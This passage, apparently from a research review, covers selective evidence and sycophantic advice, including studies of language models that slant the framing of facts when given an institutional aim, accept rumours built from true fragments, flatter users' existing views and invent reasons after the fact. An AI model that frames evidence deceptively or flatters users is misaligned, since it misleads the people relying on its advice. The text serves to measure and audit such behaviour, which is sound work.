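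Receivers' answers were fairly accurate when nobody had selected the evidence, ranging from 3 points too low to 5 points too high. Their answers were 10 to 15 points too high when the sender showed nothing, and 5 to 12 points too high when the evidence was selected. Farina and colleagues regard the errors after silence and after selection as similar in size, but selection did more damage overall because receivers encountered it in nearly every round once the sender had plenty to choose from. Even where concealment was common, senders hid only about a third of the balls they could have shown.

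A larger pool did not always make receivers less accurate. In the sessions with room for three balls, the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's answer was 0.59 when senders had three balls, 0.62 when they had ten and 0.15 when they had fifty. If the best three balls out of ten are Cs and Ds, the urn is probably yellow, so receivers can learn a lot from a weak selection out of a modest pool. With fifty balls, almost any sender can find three As. The risk of being misled therefore depends on how much evidence there is compared with the room to show it.

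Farina and colleagues explain the receivers' errors by supposing that some people fully allow for selection and others take the evidence at face value. Most earlier research on selection neglect studied people deciding alone, whereas in this game another player selected the evidence for profit. If half the readers in the supplement example neglected selection and half allowed for it, their average belief would be about 82 percent, though no reader would hold that belief. An auditor who looked only at the average could conclude that every reader was slightly too trusting, when half were badly misled.

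Some senders behaved better than the theory predicts. When choosing three balls from fifty, 17 percent showed their best balls if the urn was red but held them back if it was yellow, apparently because they didn't want to deceive anyone. They earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who played as the theory predicts. Hiring, promoting or training advisers according to sales would therefore make this reluctance to deceive less common.

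Requiring senders to show as many balls as they were allowed would have changed little where selection was the main problem, because senders there were already doing so. Raising the limit from one ball to three increased the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62 when there were ten balls, but brought no improvement when there were fifty.

The students had advantages that people taking advice rarely have. They knew the size of the pool, the exact chances and the sender's motive, and they learned the truth after every round. Farina and colleagues fixed the pool size so that receivers' errors could not come from misjudging it. Someone reading a product recommendation usually has to guess, and will probably do worse.

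### Selective truths and lies

People often mislead each other with true statements, which Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call paltering. They distinguish it from lying, which uses false statements, and from omission, which is failing to mention something. A letting agent who doesn't mention the damp in a flat is omitting it. If he also praises the new wiring so that the tenant will think the whole flat is in good repair, he is paltering.

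Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments, with more than 1,750 participants according to Time. They found that paltering is common in negotiation. Their 2014 working paper reports that it can help negotiators claim a larger share of what is at stake, but also carries risks. The NZ Herald reported that 52 percent of experienced negotiators on an executive course admitted to paltering. Participants also considered it more ethical than lying or passively leaving things out, and people who think a tactic is fairly honest have little reason to give it up or even notice that they are using it.

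Francesca Gino, a co-author of this paper, has faced allegations of data fraud over other papers. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* is a page for recording who handled the data in this paper. Being listed there is not evidence of a problem, but the percentages should be confirmed independently.

Selective truths can also be as persuasive as lies. In *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) used language models to write news-style articles that were either positive or negative about their subject, and randomly assigned people to read them. Some articles contained only selected facts from mainstream media accounts, some exaggerated, and some made things up. Fabrications had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than the effect of selected facts. Feelings and opinions have no correct answer to compare against,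 so the experiment can't show how far the articles misled readers. It does show that an article can be slanted enough to sway readers even when every sentence would pass a fact-check.

Researchers disagree about whether true messages are inherently more persuasive than false ones. Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over falsehood*, compared the two under controlled conditions. The preprint, *Truth Wins*, reports four experiments with a combined sample of 4,607, including some language models, in which messages written to be true were more persuasive than messages written to be false. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don’t People Lie More?*, conclude from their own experiments that people are wrong to believe that truth is more persuasive. Neither result is very reassuring for someone who is shown selective evidence. If true messages do persuade better, an adviser who picks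 only convenient truths will be more persuasive than one who lies. The same concern applies to an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, covered under "Changing what the adviser wants", that limited an AI system to true claims.

### How language models present a fixed set of facts

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, carried out something close to an evidence audit on language models. They wrote 160 scenarios, 20 in each of eight fields, including finance, healthcare, law and media. Each scenario has a person facing a decision, an institution with an interest in the outcome, and six facts, three supporting what the institution wants and three weighing against it. A language model drafted the facts, and the researchers reviewed all 960, revising or replacing the poor ones.

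Every model summarised each scenario twice, from the same facts in the same shuffled order, under two sets of instructions. The first was to write a concise summary to support the person's decision. The second added a role and an aim. In one scenario, the model was an enrolment specialist for a health plan, and the summary was meant to increase enrolment. Neither set included an instruction to hide anything. The researchers tested eight models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of twelve configurations.

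They scored the summaries on five measures and subtracted the neutral summary's score from that of the summary with an aim. The averages across the twelve configurations were:

| Measure | What a positive change means | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Favourable facts gain coverage relative to adverse ones | 0.006 |
| Emphasis | More of the text goes to favourable facts | 0.056 |
| Ordering | Favourable facts come earlier | 0.106 |
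| Specificity | More of the source's numbers go missing | 0.016 |
| Framing | The wording favours the institution's aim | 0.202 |

The measures use different scales, so a change in each has to be interpreted separately. Dropping one adverse fact adds 0.33 to selection, so the average change amounts to one fact in about fifty summaries. Ordering is based on every pairing of a favourable fact with an adverse one. A summary that includes all six facts has nine such pairings, and a change of 0.106 is roughly equal to one of them reversing order. Framing scores each restated fact as 1 if the wording helps the institution's aim, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it hurts. A change of 0.202 is roughly equal to raising the score of one restated fact in five by one point.

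The models left out very little. When given an aim, they included 98.9 percent of favourable facts and 98.5 percent of adverse ones, compared with 99.3 and 99.6 percent without one. The worst case was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which included 99.2 percent of adverse facts without an aim and 95.8 percent with one. But framing shifted significantly in all twelve configurations, ordering in eleven and emphasis in seven.

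The health plan illustrates these shifts. One fact was that a family could have to pay up to $8,900 a year out of pocket. The neutral summary gave the figure and warned that costs could be unpredictable. The other called it "just $8,900" and described it as a cap on the family's costs. The plan covered care outside its network only in emergencies, which the second summary called an "emergency safety net". Both summaries included all six facts, so an auditor who checked only whether each fact was present would have passed them both.

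Larger models were not consistently more neutral, and step-by-step reasoning increased the distortion in some models and reduced it in others. The distortion was strongest in media, workplace and finance scenarios, where promotional language is familiar, and close to zero in law for most models. Telling two of the models to cover every fact and not to soften or amplify any reduced the framing shift from 0.185 to 0.065 in one and from 0.234 to 0.087 in the other. A plain instruction can therefore remove much of the slant, at least when whoever deploys the system wants to give one.

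The selection results are more solid than the framing results, because the small language model that did the scoring agreed with a human check on 98 percent of decisions about whether a sentence contained a fact, but on only 79 percent of framing judgments. The neutral instructions also differed from the other set by telling the models being tested to use only the facts provided. Removing that sentence for two models reduced the ordering shift from 0.092 to 0.071 in one and from 0.085 to 0.055 in the other, but both shifts remained significant.

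Giannouris and colleagues also checked whether the scores matched human impressions. Two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which was which. For the pairs with the highest distortion scores, they judged 56 percent of the time that the summary with an aim gave a rosier impression than the facts justified, compared with 14 percent for the pairs with the lowest scores. The annotators were judging how a reasonable reader might react, and nobody made a real decision. The study therefore shows that an aim changes what models write, but not how many people would choose badly as a result.

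#### What an invariance test would catch

Ordering and framing are differences of presentation, and invariance tests exist to detect those. A researcher could randomly assign people to the neutral health plan summary or the slanted one and compare how many enrol. Both contain the same six facts, so a difference would be a failure of invariance, and it would measure the influence of the model's presentation directly. (The slanted summary also claimed that the restriction keeps premiums low, which wasn't among the facts, and the researcher would have to cut that first.)

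The more usual test rewords the question to the model or swaps a survival rate for a death rate. It would miss the slant if the model kept putting the benefits first and calling the costs manageable, because the slant would then be part of the shift common to all versions. To catch it, the researcher has to vary what the model is using to slant its answer, for example by shuffling the order of its points or removing its adjectives. Neither change would restore a fact that the model left out.

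#### Whether a fixed pool understates omission

The low rate of omission in *JANUS* may be largely due to its design. Six short facts fit easily into a summary, so the models never had to choose between them. The students in the urn game who could show every ball were in a similar position, but they concealed far more than the models did. An AI system that searches the web may find fifty relevant pages and report three, which makes it more like the students who could show only some of their balls. Those students relied mainly on selecting which balls to show.

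A fixed pool therefore probably understates omission in open search, but *JANUS* gives no basis for estimating by how much. Results from students playing for money may not apply well to language models. Even a neutral summary of fifty pages would leave out most of the material, so counting omissions would not be enough. A better test would keep the paired instructions, give the model sixty facts and room for six, and check whether giving it an aim changes which six it picks. An adviser might also choose examples to suit what the user already believes, a kind of sycophancy discussed under "Confidence and the movement of beliefs".

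### Conclusions that true fragments do not support

The examples so far left out a fact, but readers can also go wrong by adding a connection that the facts don't establish. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using AI agents that read social media and summarise events for a user. For each of 1,090 rumours about six news events, they arranged true fragments into posts that suggested the rumour without stating it as fact. Twelve of the fourteen models they tested accepted the rumours in more than 65 percent of runs.

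In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported his death. The agent concluded that he was the first victim, which neither post established. In another, a count of thirteen people appeared near reports of a siege, and the agent took it as the number of hostages. Acceptance of such conclusions stayed above 50 percent even when five agents voted or another model reviewed their reports alongside the posts. They had all read the same fragments in the same arrangement, so their agreement added no evidence.

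An auditor who checked each post would have found them all true. The auditor would also need to check whether anything in the evidence directly supports each conclusion. Hu and colleagues built a similar check into a trial monitor, which flags a story if no single post directly supports its conclusion. Giving models the monitor's assessment raised the accuracy of their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

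The study also measured how strongly each post pulled the agents towards a conclusion. Posts that supplied valid evidence and posts that only invited a guess produced similar patterns, so the strength of a post's influence did not show whether that influence was justified.

This study tested AI systems, not people, so its acceptance rates aren't estimates for human readers. People may know more about the events or distrust the source, but they may also read faster and check less. The results matter most directly when someone relies on an AI system to read the evidence for them, because any error the system makes reaches the user as a finished conclusion.

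### Who decides what the full record contains

Every comparison so far has assumed that somebody knows the full pool of evidence. Giannouris and colleagues knew theirs because they wrote it. In an audit of real advice, somebody has to decide what belongs in the pool, and the result can depend heavily on that decision.

In the supplement example, one auditor might reject two of the adverse studies as badly run, leaving five favourable results and three adverse ones. A fair reader of that record would be 80 percent sure that the supplement works. Another auditor might accept all ten studies and find three unpublished adverse ones, and a fair reader would then be only 11 percent sure. The woman who ended up 94 percent sure is 14 points too confident by the first audit and 83 points too confident by the second. Both auditors can defend their choices, and a manufacturer who pays for the audit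 will prefer the first.

This difficulty may help explain why researchers have measured omission so little. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, related to deception by language models. All 50 tested for made-up content, but only nine tested for omission, and only three touched on statements that are true but misleading. Shi and colleagues point out that a test for omission requires someone to specify what the model should have said.

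An auditor can make the choice of pool less arbitrary by fixing the rules for inclusion before seeing what the adviser picked, and by reporting the result for several reasonable pools. If the adviser's selection looks slanted compared with every pool, the dispute over which to use matters less. Another approach is to let people with opposing interests nominate evidence, as in a court, but they can also mislead by accusing each other of leaving things out. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* compares a court where two sides choose what to disclose with one where each side can also question the other to suggest that it withheld something. Fluet and Lanzi find that this questioning makes judgments worse without suitable safeguards.

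#### Search logs

When an AI system gathers its own evidence, an auditor can check its search log to see which sources it opened. If the system opened all five adverse studies but its answer mentions none, failure to find them can't explain the omission. The log also gives the auditor a minimum pool of available evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what the system should have read.

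But selection can start earlier, with the search terms. A system that searches for "benefits of the supplement" may never find an adverse study, and an auditor who compares its summary only with the pages it opened would judge the summary faithful. The search terms are in the log, so the auditor can repeat the search with neutral terms and see what else appears. The log is less useful when a model answers from what it learned in training, because there is no record of which studies it could have recalled.

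#### Reasoning records

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning includes a plan to leave out the adverse studies because they would put the customer off, this is strong evidence that the omission was deliberate. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the omission was accidental, since a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer.

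Explanations given afterwards are even weaker evidence. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. A researcher tells a model to secretly choose a number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number some turns later. If the researcher replays the same conversation and allows randomness only in the final answer, the model may name different numbers. Its state before that answer was identical every time, so the differences can't come from different earlier choices. Similarly, a model that explains why it left out five studies may be coming up with the reason only when asked.

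Changing the circumstances gives better evidence than asking for reasons. In experiments with two families of openly available models, Shkolnikov found that what the recipient already knew could affect a model's preference for a misleading answer. An auditor could run a similar test on the supplement example by telling the adviser, in half the runs, that the customer already has all ten studies. If the adviser mentions the adverse results mainly in those runs, then whether it omits them depends on what it thinks the customer knows, whatever the reasoning record contains.

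## Confidence and the movement of beliefs

A salesman who selects evidence for profit usually slants it the same way for every customer, but a sycophantic adviser affirms whatever each user already believes, so two users who disagree can both come away more certain. Batista and Griffiths (2026) point out in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a chatbot is likely to say yes both to someone who asks whether films are getting longer and to someone who asks whether they are getting shorter.

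Advice like this increases overconfidence, a stable bias in which people are surer than their record of right answers justifies. The amateur investor from earlier might expect 70 percent of his share picks to beat the market when only 45 percent do. After his broker praises his instincts, he might expect 85 percent to beat it.

### A chatbot that draws its examples from the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths model a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly but makes one wrong assumption about the chatbot. She gives each hypothesis a probability based on the evidence she has seen, then mentions one to the chatbot. If she thinks a hypothesis is 30 percent likely, she mentions it 30 percent of the time. A fair chatbot ignores her guess and draws an example from the world as it is. A sycophantic chatbot draws an example from the world as it would be if her guess were true. She can't tell which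 kind of chatbot she is using, and treats the example as independent evidence either way.

Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, and she gives each 50 percent. One kind of evidence turns up with probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if B is true. Seeing it multiplies her odds on A by 4, which takes her to 80 percent. Not seeing it takes her to 20 percent. If she mentions A, the sycophantic chatbot behaves as if A were true, and her belief in A will on average be:

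0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If she mentions B, her average belief in A falls to 0.32, so her belief in B rises to 0.68. Half of all users mention A and half mention B, so the average belief in A across users is still 0.50.

The same thing happens with any number of hypotheses. Across all users, the chance of receiving a piece of evidence d is the sum, over every hypothesis h, of the share who mention h times the probability of d under h. Since users mention hypotheses as often as they believe them, this sum equals p(d), the probability that they themselves gave to seeing d. That is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so it cancels:

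average later belief in h = sum over d of p(d) × [p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)] = p(h)

If an individual user sticks with her first guess and keeps asking, however, the chatbot draws every new example from that guess. In the example with A and B, her average belief in it reaches 0.90 after five examples and approaches certainty after many. But the chatbot used no evidence about which hypothesis is true, so her guess is still right only half the time. A fair chatbot would have led her towards the true hypothesis.

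The user's only mistake in this model is selection neglect. She doesn't want to be proved right or favour agreeable evidence. If she knew how the chatbot chose its examples, she would see that they were equally likely whether A or B was true, and would stay at 50 percent. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another modelling study, in which a user who updates perfectly can still spiral into false confidence with a sycophantic chatbot.

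### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the model with a version of a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. In the original, people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Most propose triples that fit their guess. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" tries 8-10-12, is told that it fits the rule, and grows more confident. Testing such triples is often sensible, but it misleads people when the true rule is broader than their guess, because every test then succeeds.

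In the new version, a chatbot, GPT-5.1, supplied the triples. The 557 online participants played three rounds, and the true rule was that all three numbers were even. In each round they saw a triple, stated their guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The researchers randomly assigned participants to chatbots with different instructions. One chatbot picked triples that fitted the participant's guess, and another picked triples that broke it, such as 2-8-14 for someone who had guessed "increases by 2". Both chose only triples that satisfied the true rule. A third worked through a fixed list of random even numbers, and the default chatbot had no instructions about choosing triples.

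| Chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Random even triples | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Triples that broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Triples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about triples, and 11.8 percent of its users found the rule.

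The results on confidence are stronger than those on discovery. Confidence rose with confirming triples and fell with contradicting ones, a difference of 30 points. Discovery alone does not explain the difference, because even among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming triples and fell by 15.8 with contradicting ones. Most people who saw random triples also failed to find the rule, but they ended up doubting their answers.

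The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting triples was not statistically significant. The default chatbot did significantly worse than the contradicting one only on a one-sided test. The gap between random triples and the default chatbot was much larger, at 23.6 points (95 percent confidence interval 13 to 34), though Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison. They also report that the default and confirming chatbots were statistically equivalent, but for discovery they counted differences of up to 11.9 points as equivalent, which is more than either group's discovery rate.

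Uneven dropout is another concern. Final confidence ratings are missing for 16.1 percent of the people who saw random triples, compared with 1.8 percent of those who saw confirming ones. People whose guesses kept failing may have been quicker to give up. But even if everyone missing from the random group had become 100 points more confident, the group's average would still have fallen by about 32 points. Dropout therefore can't explain why average confidence fell, though it could have changed the size of the fall.

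Participants could also change their guess between rounds, so someone who was 60 percent sure of one rule and later 75 percent sure of another counts as 15 points more confident, even though her belief in the first rule has fallen sharply. The experiment measured how sure people were of their current guess, while the model describes how belief in a single fixed hypothesis changes.

The task was abstract, took about five minutes and had little at stake. Batista and Griffiths suggest that effects on political or social beliefs could be weaker, because people hold those beliefs more firmly, or stronger, because developers train models to avoid giving offence.

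### Politics and personal quarrels

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied political beliefs in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the designs. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their views on gun control and their certainty before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot either affirmed their views, questioned them, followed no special instructions, or talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In the third, the researchers separated a sycophantic chatbot's presentation of one-sided facts from its validation of the user.

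Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. The chatbots' one-sided selection of facts mainly caused these changes, and validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot that didn't flatter people could therefore still entrench their views.

Nobody can mark an opinion on gun control right or wrong, so the extra certainty wasn't necessarily a mistake. People's ratings of themselves are stronger evidence of error. When comparing themselves with the average person, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot gave themselves higher ratings for traits such as intelligence and empathy. Random assignment makes the groups about equally intelligent at the start, and a short conversation about politics is unlikely to have changed that. Unless people had been underrating themselves, the higher ratings were less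 accurate.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but eleven language models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being the writer in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed the writer's behaviour or agreed with the community. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight turns. The table gives the effect of sycophancy in points on seven-point scales.

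| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own past conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

*Science* published a correction to the paper in April 2026, after the version that contains these figures.

The first two experiments also show a common shift in real data. Cheng and colleagues gave half the replies a warm, human tone and the other half a neutral, machine-like one. Neither the tone nor labeling the reply as coming from a human or an AI system had a significant effect on either outcome. A researcher who varied only the tone or the label would have found stable judgments, even though the reply's content moved people by up to two points on a seven-point scale.

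The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) suggests how this might work. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's point of view. This omission resembles the selective evidence described in the previous section, because the user hears only the considerations on her own side.

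Every participant received either sycophantic or critical advice, so the experiments can't separate how much the sycophantic advice raised people's confidence from how much the critical advice lowered it.

### When a sycophantic chatbot improves choices

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did include a comparison without advice, and reached a much more favourable result. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included estimating a tax bill, forecasting a company's earnings and deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first discussed the decision with a chatbot for up to four minutes.

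The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

Instructing a second version of the chatbot to help participants feel confident in their leaning raised the 29-point difference to 59. People with opposite leanings converged less after talking to this version, so sycophancy did influence them. But their choices were not significantly further apart than those of people who had no conversation. However, 82 percent of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that AI advice would push people further apart.

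The difference from the rule-discovery experiment probably depends on what else the chatbot contributes. In the puzzle, the triples were the main evidence, so a chatbot that chose confirming ones left participants with little else to learn from. A conversation about a tax bill can be full of flattery and still include the right calculation. Most people lean one way without having considered everything, so a chatbot that gives three arguments for their side and two against may still tell them something new about the other side.

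Confidence also rose, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the others. Accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations, but a researcher who had measured only confidence might have attributed the rise in confidence to sycophancy. It is still unclear whether participants became overconfident, because the gains in confidence and accuracy are on different scales.

### Changes of belief that someone could have predicted

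Some tests of belief need no ground truth. They rely on the martingale property, the rule that a sound reasoner's expected later belief equals her present one. If a woman expects tomorrow's evidence to make her more confident on average, she has reason to be more confident today. She can still expect to learn something. With a fair chatbot in the earlier example, she knows she will move from 50 percent to either 80 or 20, but not which.

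A researcher can test advice this way by recording people's beliefs before and after they receive it, across many people and questions, and checking whether anything known beforehand predicts the direction of change. The table shows the average belief in A after one piece of evidence, when everyone starts at 0.50 and A is true in half of all cases.

| Adviser | Users who mention A | Users who mention B | All users |
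|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sycophantic | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Always favours A | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

A test that pools all users would not detect the sycophantic adviser, so the researcher has to split users by the hypothesis they mentioned. Within each group, beliefs move by 18 points in a direction predictable from the users' first messages.

An adviser who always pushes one way is easier to catch, because the pooled average moves as well. For a salesman, A could be the claim that a product is worth its price. The researcher would check whether customers' belief in A rises on average across many products. One product isn't enough, because if it is worth its price, an honest salesman's evidence also takes customers to 0.68 on average. Across a range of good and bad products, honest evidence should raise customers' opinion of some and lower it of others. If customers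 start with an accurate idea of how many products are worth their price, these changes should average out to zero.

These tests measure only changes, so they can't detect an error the adviser leaves alone, such as the overconfidence of an investor whose broker says nothing and collects fees.

### How far beliefs move and how much doubt they remove

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used the martingale property to work out how much a sound reasoner's beliefs should move in total. They measure movement by the square of each change in probability. They measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when someone is at 50 percent and zero when she is certain. If p₀ is the belief before the evidence and p₁ the belief after it, the martingale property implies that:

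average of (p₁ − p₀)² = p₀(1 − p₀) − average of p₁(1 − p₁)

Expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. A user who goes from 50 percent to 80 has moved by 0.3² = 0.09, and her uncertainty has also fallen by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. If a salesman's stories take a customer from 50 percent to 80, back to 50 and up to 80 again, her movement adds up to 0.27, but her uncertainty has still fallen by only 0.09. If customers regularly show this much excess movement, they are overreacting to what they hear.

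The comparison helps detect advice that sways people back and forth, but it can't detect the sycophantic adviser. That adviser's users also go from 50 percent to either 80 or 20, so their movement and their reduction in uncertainty are both 0.09. Splitting users by the hypothesis they mentioned doesn't help, because the measure doesn't depend on which way beliefs move.

The test can catch an adviser who pushes everyone towards A if customers start out doubtful. Customers who begin at 20 percent move to 50 percent in four cases out of five and to about 6 percent in the rest. The movement of their beliefs averages 0.08, while their uncertainty increases by 0.05.

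Imprecise measurement can make a sound reasoner appear to overreact. A woman whose belief stays at 50 percent might answer 45 one day and 55 the next, which counts as movement although she has learned nothing. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this problem in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, a study of how language models choose chemistry and biology experiments, and found that the models still overreacted to new data. Applying the test to people will require a similar correction, because people rarely know their own beliefs to the nearest percentage point.

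### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the martingale property into a single number for language models. They fit a straight line to a set of belief changes:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error

When the score, β₁, is positive, beliefs that start higher tend to rise relative to those that start lower, a pattern He and colleagues call entrenchment. For example, a score of 0.1 means that a belief starting 10 points higher gains 1 point more. When the score is negative, beliefs that start higher tend to fall relative to those that start lower, which suggests overreaction.

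The researchers tested six language models released in 2024 and 2025 on forecasting questions, debates from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions about accepting scientific papers. Another model estimated how strongly each step of the reasoning expressed a belief. When models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. Asking for critical thinking barely changed the average score across all tests, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question instead, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

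Imprecise measurement probably doesn't explain these positive scores. If a starting belief is measured too high, the next measurement will tend to be lower, which lowers the score. Random error would therefore have made entrenchment look weaker than it was.

He and colleagues suggest extending the method to sycophancy and to systems in which people and AI interact. The obvious way is to record a person's belief before and after advice, but the score alone can then be misleading. Suppose customers start out 20, 50 or 80 percent confident that A is true, and a salesman always presents evidence as if it were. On average they end up at 41, 68 and 85 percent respectively. All three averages rise, but the doubters had more room to move, so the score is −0.26. Someone who looked only at the score would conclude that customers were overreacting and would miss the average rise of 15 points. Studies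 therefore have to report the average change as well.

With a sycophantic adviser, the score depends on how users decide what to say. If they mention whichever hypothesis they think more likely, those who start at 80 percent rise to 85 and those who start at 20 fall to 15, so the score is positive. But if they mention hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, as in Batista and Griffiths's model, the average change is zero at every starting belief, and the score is zero too. The researcher therefore has to record what each user said.

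### When predictable movement is a correction

The main objection to these tests is that beliefs can move predictably because they were wrong to begin with. The martingale property describes what a person should expect from her own point of view, and a researcher will observe it only if people's starting beliefs are right on average.

About half of households need the boiler inspection, but suppose homeowners put their chance of needing one at 10 percent. A fair adviser shows them evidence as informative as in the example with A and B, and they update correctly. Half of them see evidence that points to a problem and raise their estimate to 31 percent, while the other half lower theirs to about 3 percent, so the average rises from 10 to 17 percent. The researcher could have predicted this increase, even though the adviser was honest and the homeowners are now closer to the truth.

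In Conlon and Schwardmann's results, participants' choices moved predictably away from their initial leanings and became more accurate. A test that counted any predictable movement as exploitation would have classified advice that helped people as exploitation.

The objection applies to sycophancy too. People who say they are 50 percent sure of A but choose to mention A may know more than they admit. If they are right 68 percent of the time, an adviser who moves them to 68 percent has corrected their underconfidence. A researcher can rule this out by randomly assigning which hypothesis each user mentions. The choice then carries no information about which hypothesis is true, so if belief in A averages 68 percent among users told to mention A and 32 percent among those told to mention B, prior knowledge can't explain the difference.

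A simpler version needs no human participants. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their chatbot standard opening messages for each of the 30 tasks, one for each possible leaning. The chatbot was 23 points more likely to raise an argument in its first reply if it supported the leaning in the message. The decision was the same in both messages, so the leaning caused the difference. This is good evidence that the advice was slanted, but it doesn't prove that the advice did harm, since people's choices still improved.

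Random assignment can't show whether an adviser is misleading people if he pushes everyone's beliefs in the same direction. If customers' opinions of a salesman's products rise steadily, either he is misleading them or they had been too pessimistic. Giving another group the full record of evidence, as in an evidence audit, would help distinguish the two. Where no such record exists, the researcher needs some questions with known answers.

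### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. To measure it, a researcher collects many answers, groups them by confidence and counts how many in each group were right. If people were 80 percent sure of 200 answers and 120 were correct, they were right 60 percent of the time and overconfident by 20 points. Each group needs to be fairly large, because even with 100 answers the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

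Comparing people who received advice with people who didn't shows whether the adviser made them overconfident. Checking calibration also reveals errors that the adviser left in place, such as the investor's belief that 70 percent of his picks will win. But people can be perfectly calibrated and know nothing. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question about A and B is right half the time, which matches her stated confidence.

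The Brier score avoids this problem because it takes both calibration and knowledge into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, so lower scores are better. In the example with A and B, a user without advice stays at 50 percent and scores 0.25. A fair adviser's evidence takes her to 80 percent for one hypothesis, and that hypothesis is true 80 percent of the time, so she scores 0.16. A sycophantic adviser leaves her just as confident, but the hypothesis she now favours is true only half the time, so her score worsens to 0.34. Comparing movement with uncertainty does not distinguish these two advisers.

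#### Whether calibration carries over

People often want advice on questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether to leave a job or apologise to a friend. An adviser that improves people's calibration on general knowledge might still make them overconfident about these questions.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives some reason for optimism. They found no significant difference in how far advice drew people together between tasks with a correct answer and tasks without one, and confidence rose by similar amounts in both. If better information raised both confidence and accuracy in tasks with a correct answer, it may have done the same in the others. But they could not measure accuracy in tasks without a correct answer, and confidence could have risen there for a different reason.

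The results of He and colleagues suggest more caution. When models reasoned step by step, the average Martingale Score was 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on paper reviews and 0.103 on the Reddit debates. Models were most entrenched where it was hardest to check them. In forecasting, higher Martingale Scores were also associated with worse Brier scores, which supports using the Martingale Score as a stand-in for accuracy when answers are missing. But He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate this link for paper reviews, possibly because decisions to accept papers are unreliable. The Reddit debates had no measure of accuracy to compare the scores with.

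These scores describe models reasoning on their own, so they can't establish how people's calibration changes after advice. They suggest that two sets of questions can share a format without being comparable. Similarly, Collins and colleagues found that a student's coherence on other topics was a poor guide to accuracy on a new one.

The best check questions therefore closely resemble the questions people care about. For a financial adviser, they could be forecasts that can be checked within months, mixed in with advice about retirement. For advice on quarrels, a researcher could ask each user to predict how the other person would describe the dispute, and then ask the other person. If a user is 90 percent sure that her friend has forgiven her, but friends in such cases have done so half the time, she is overconfident about something that directly affects whether she should apologise.

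## Planted errors as a test of deference

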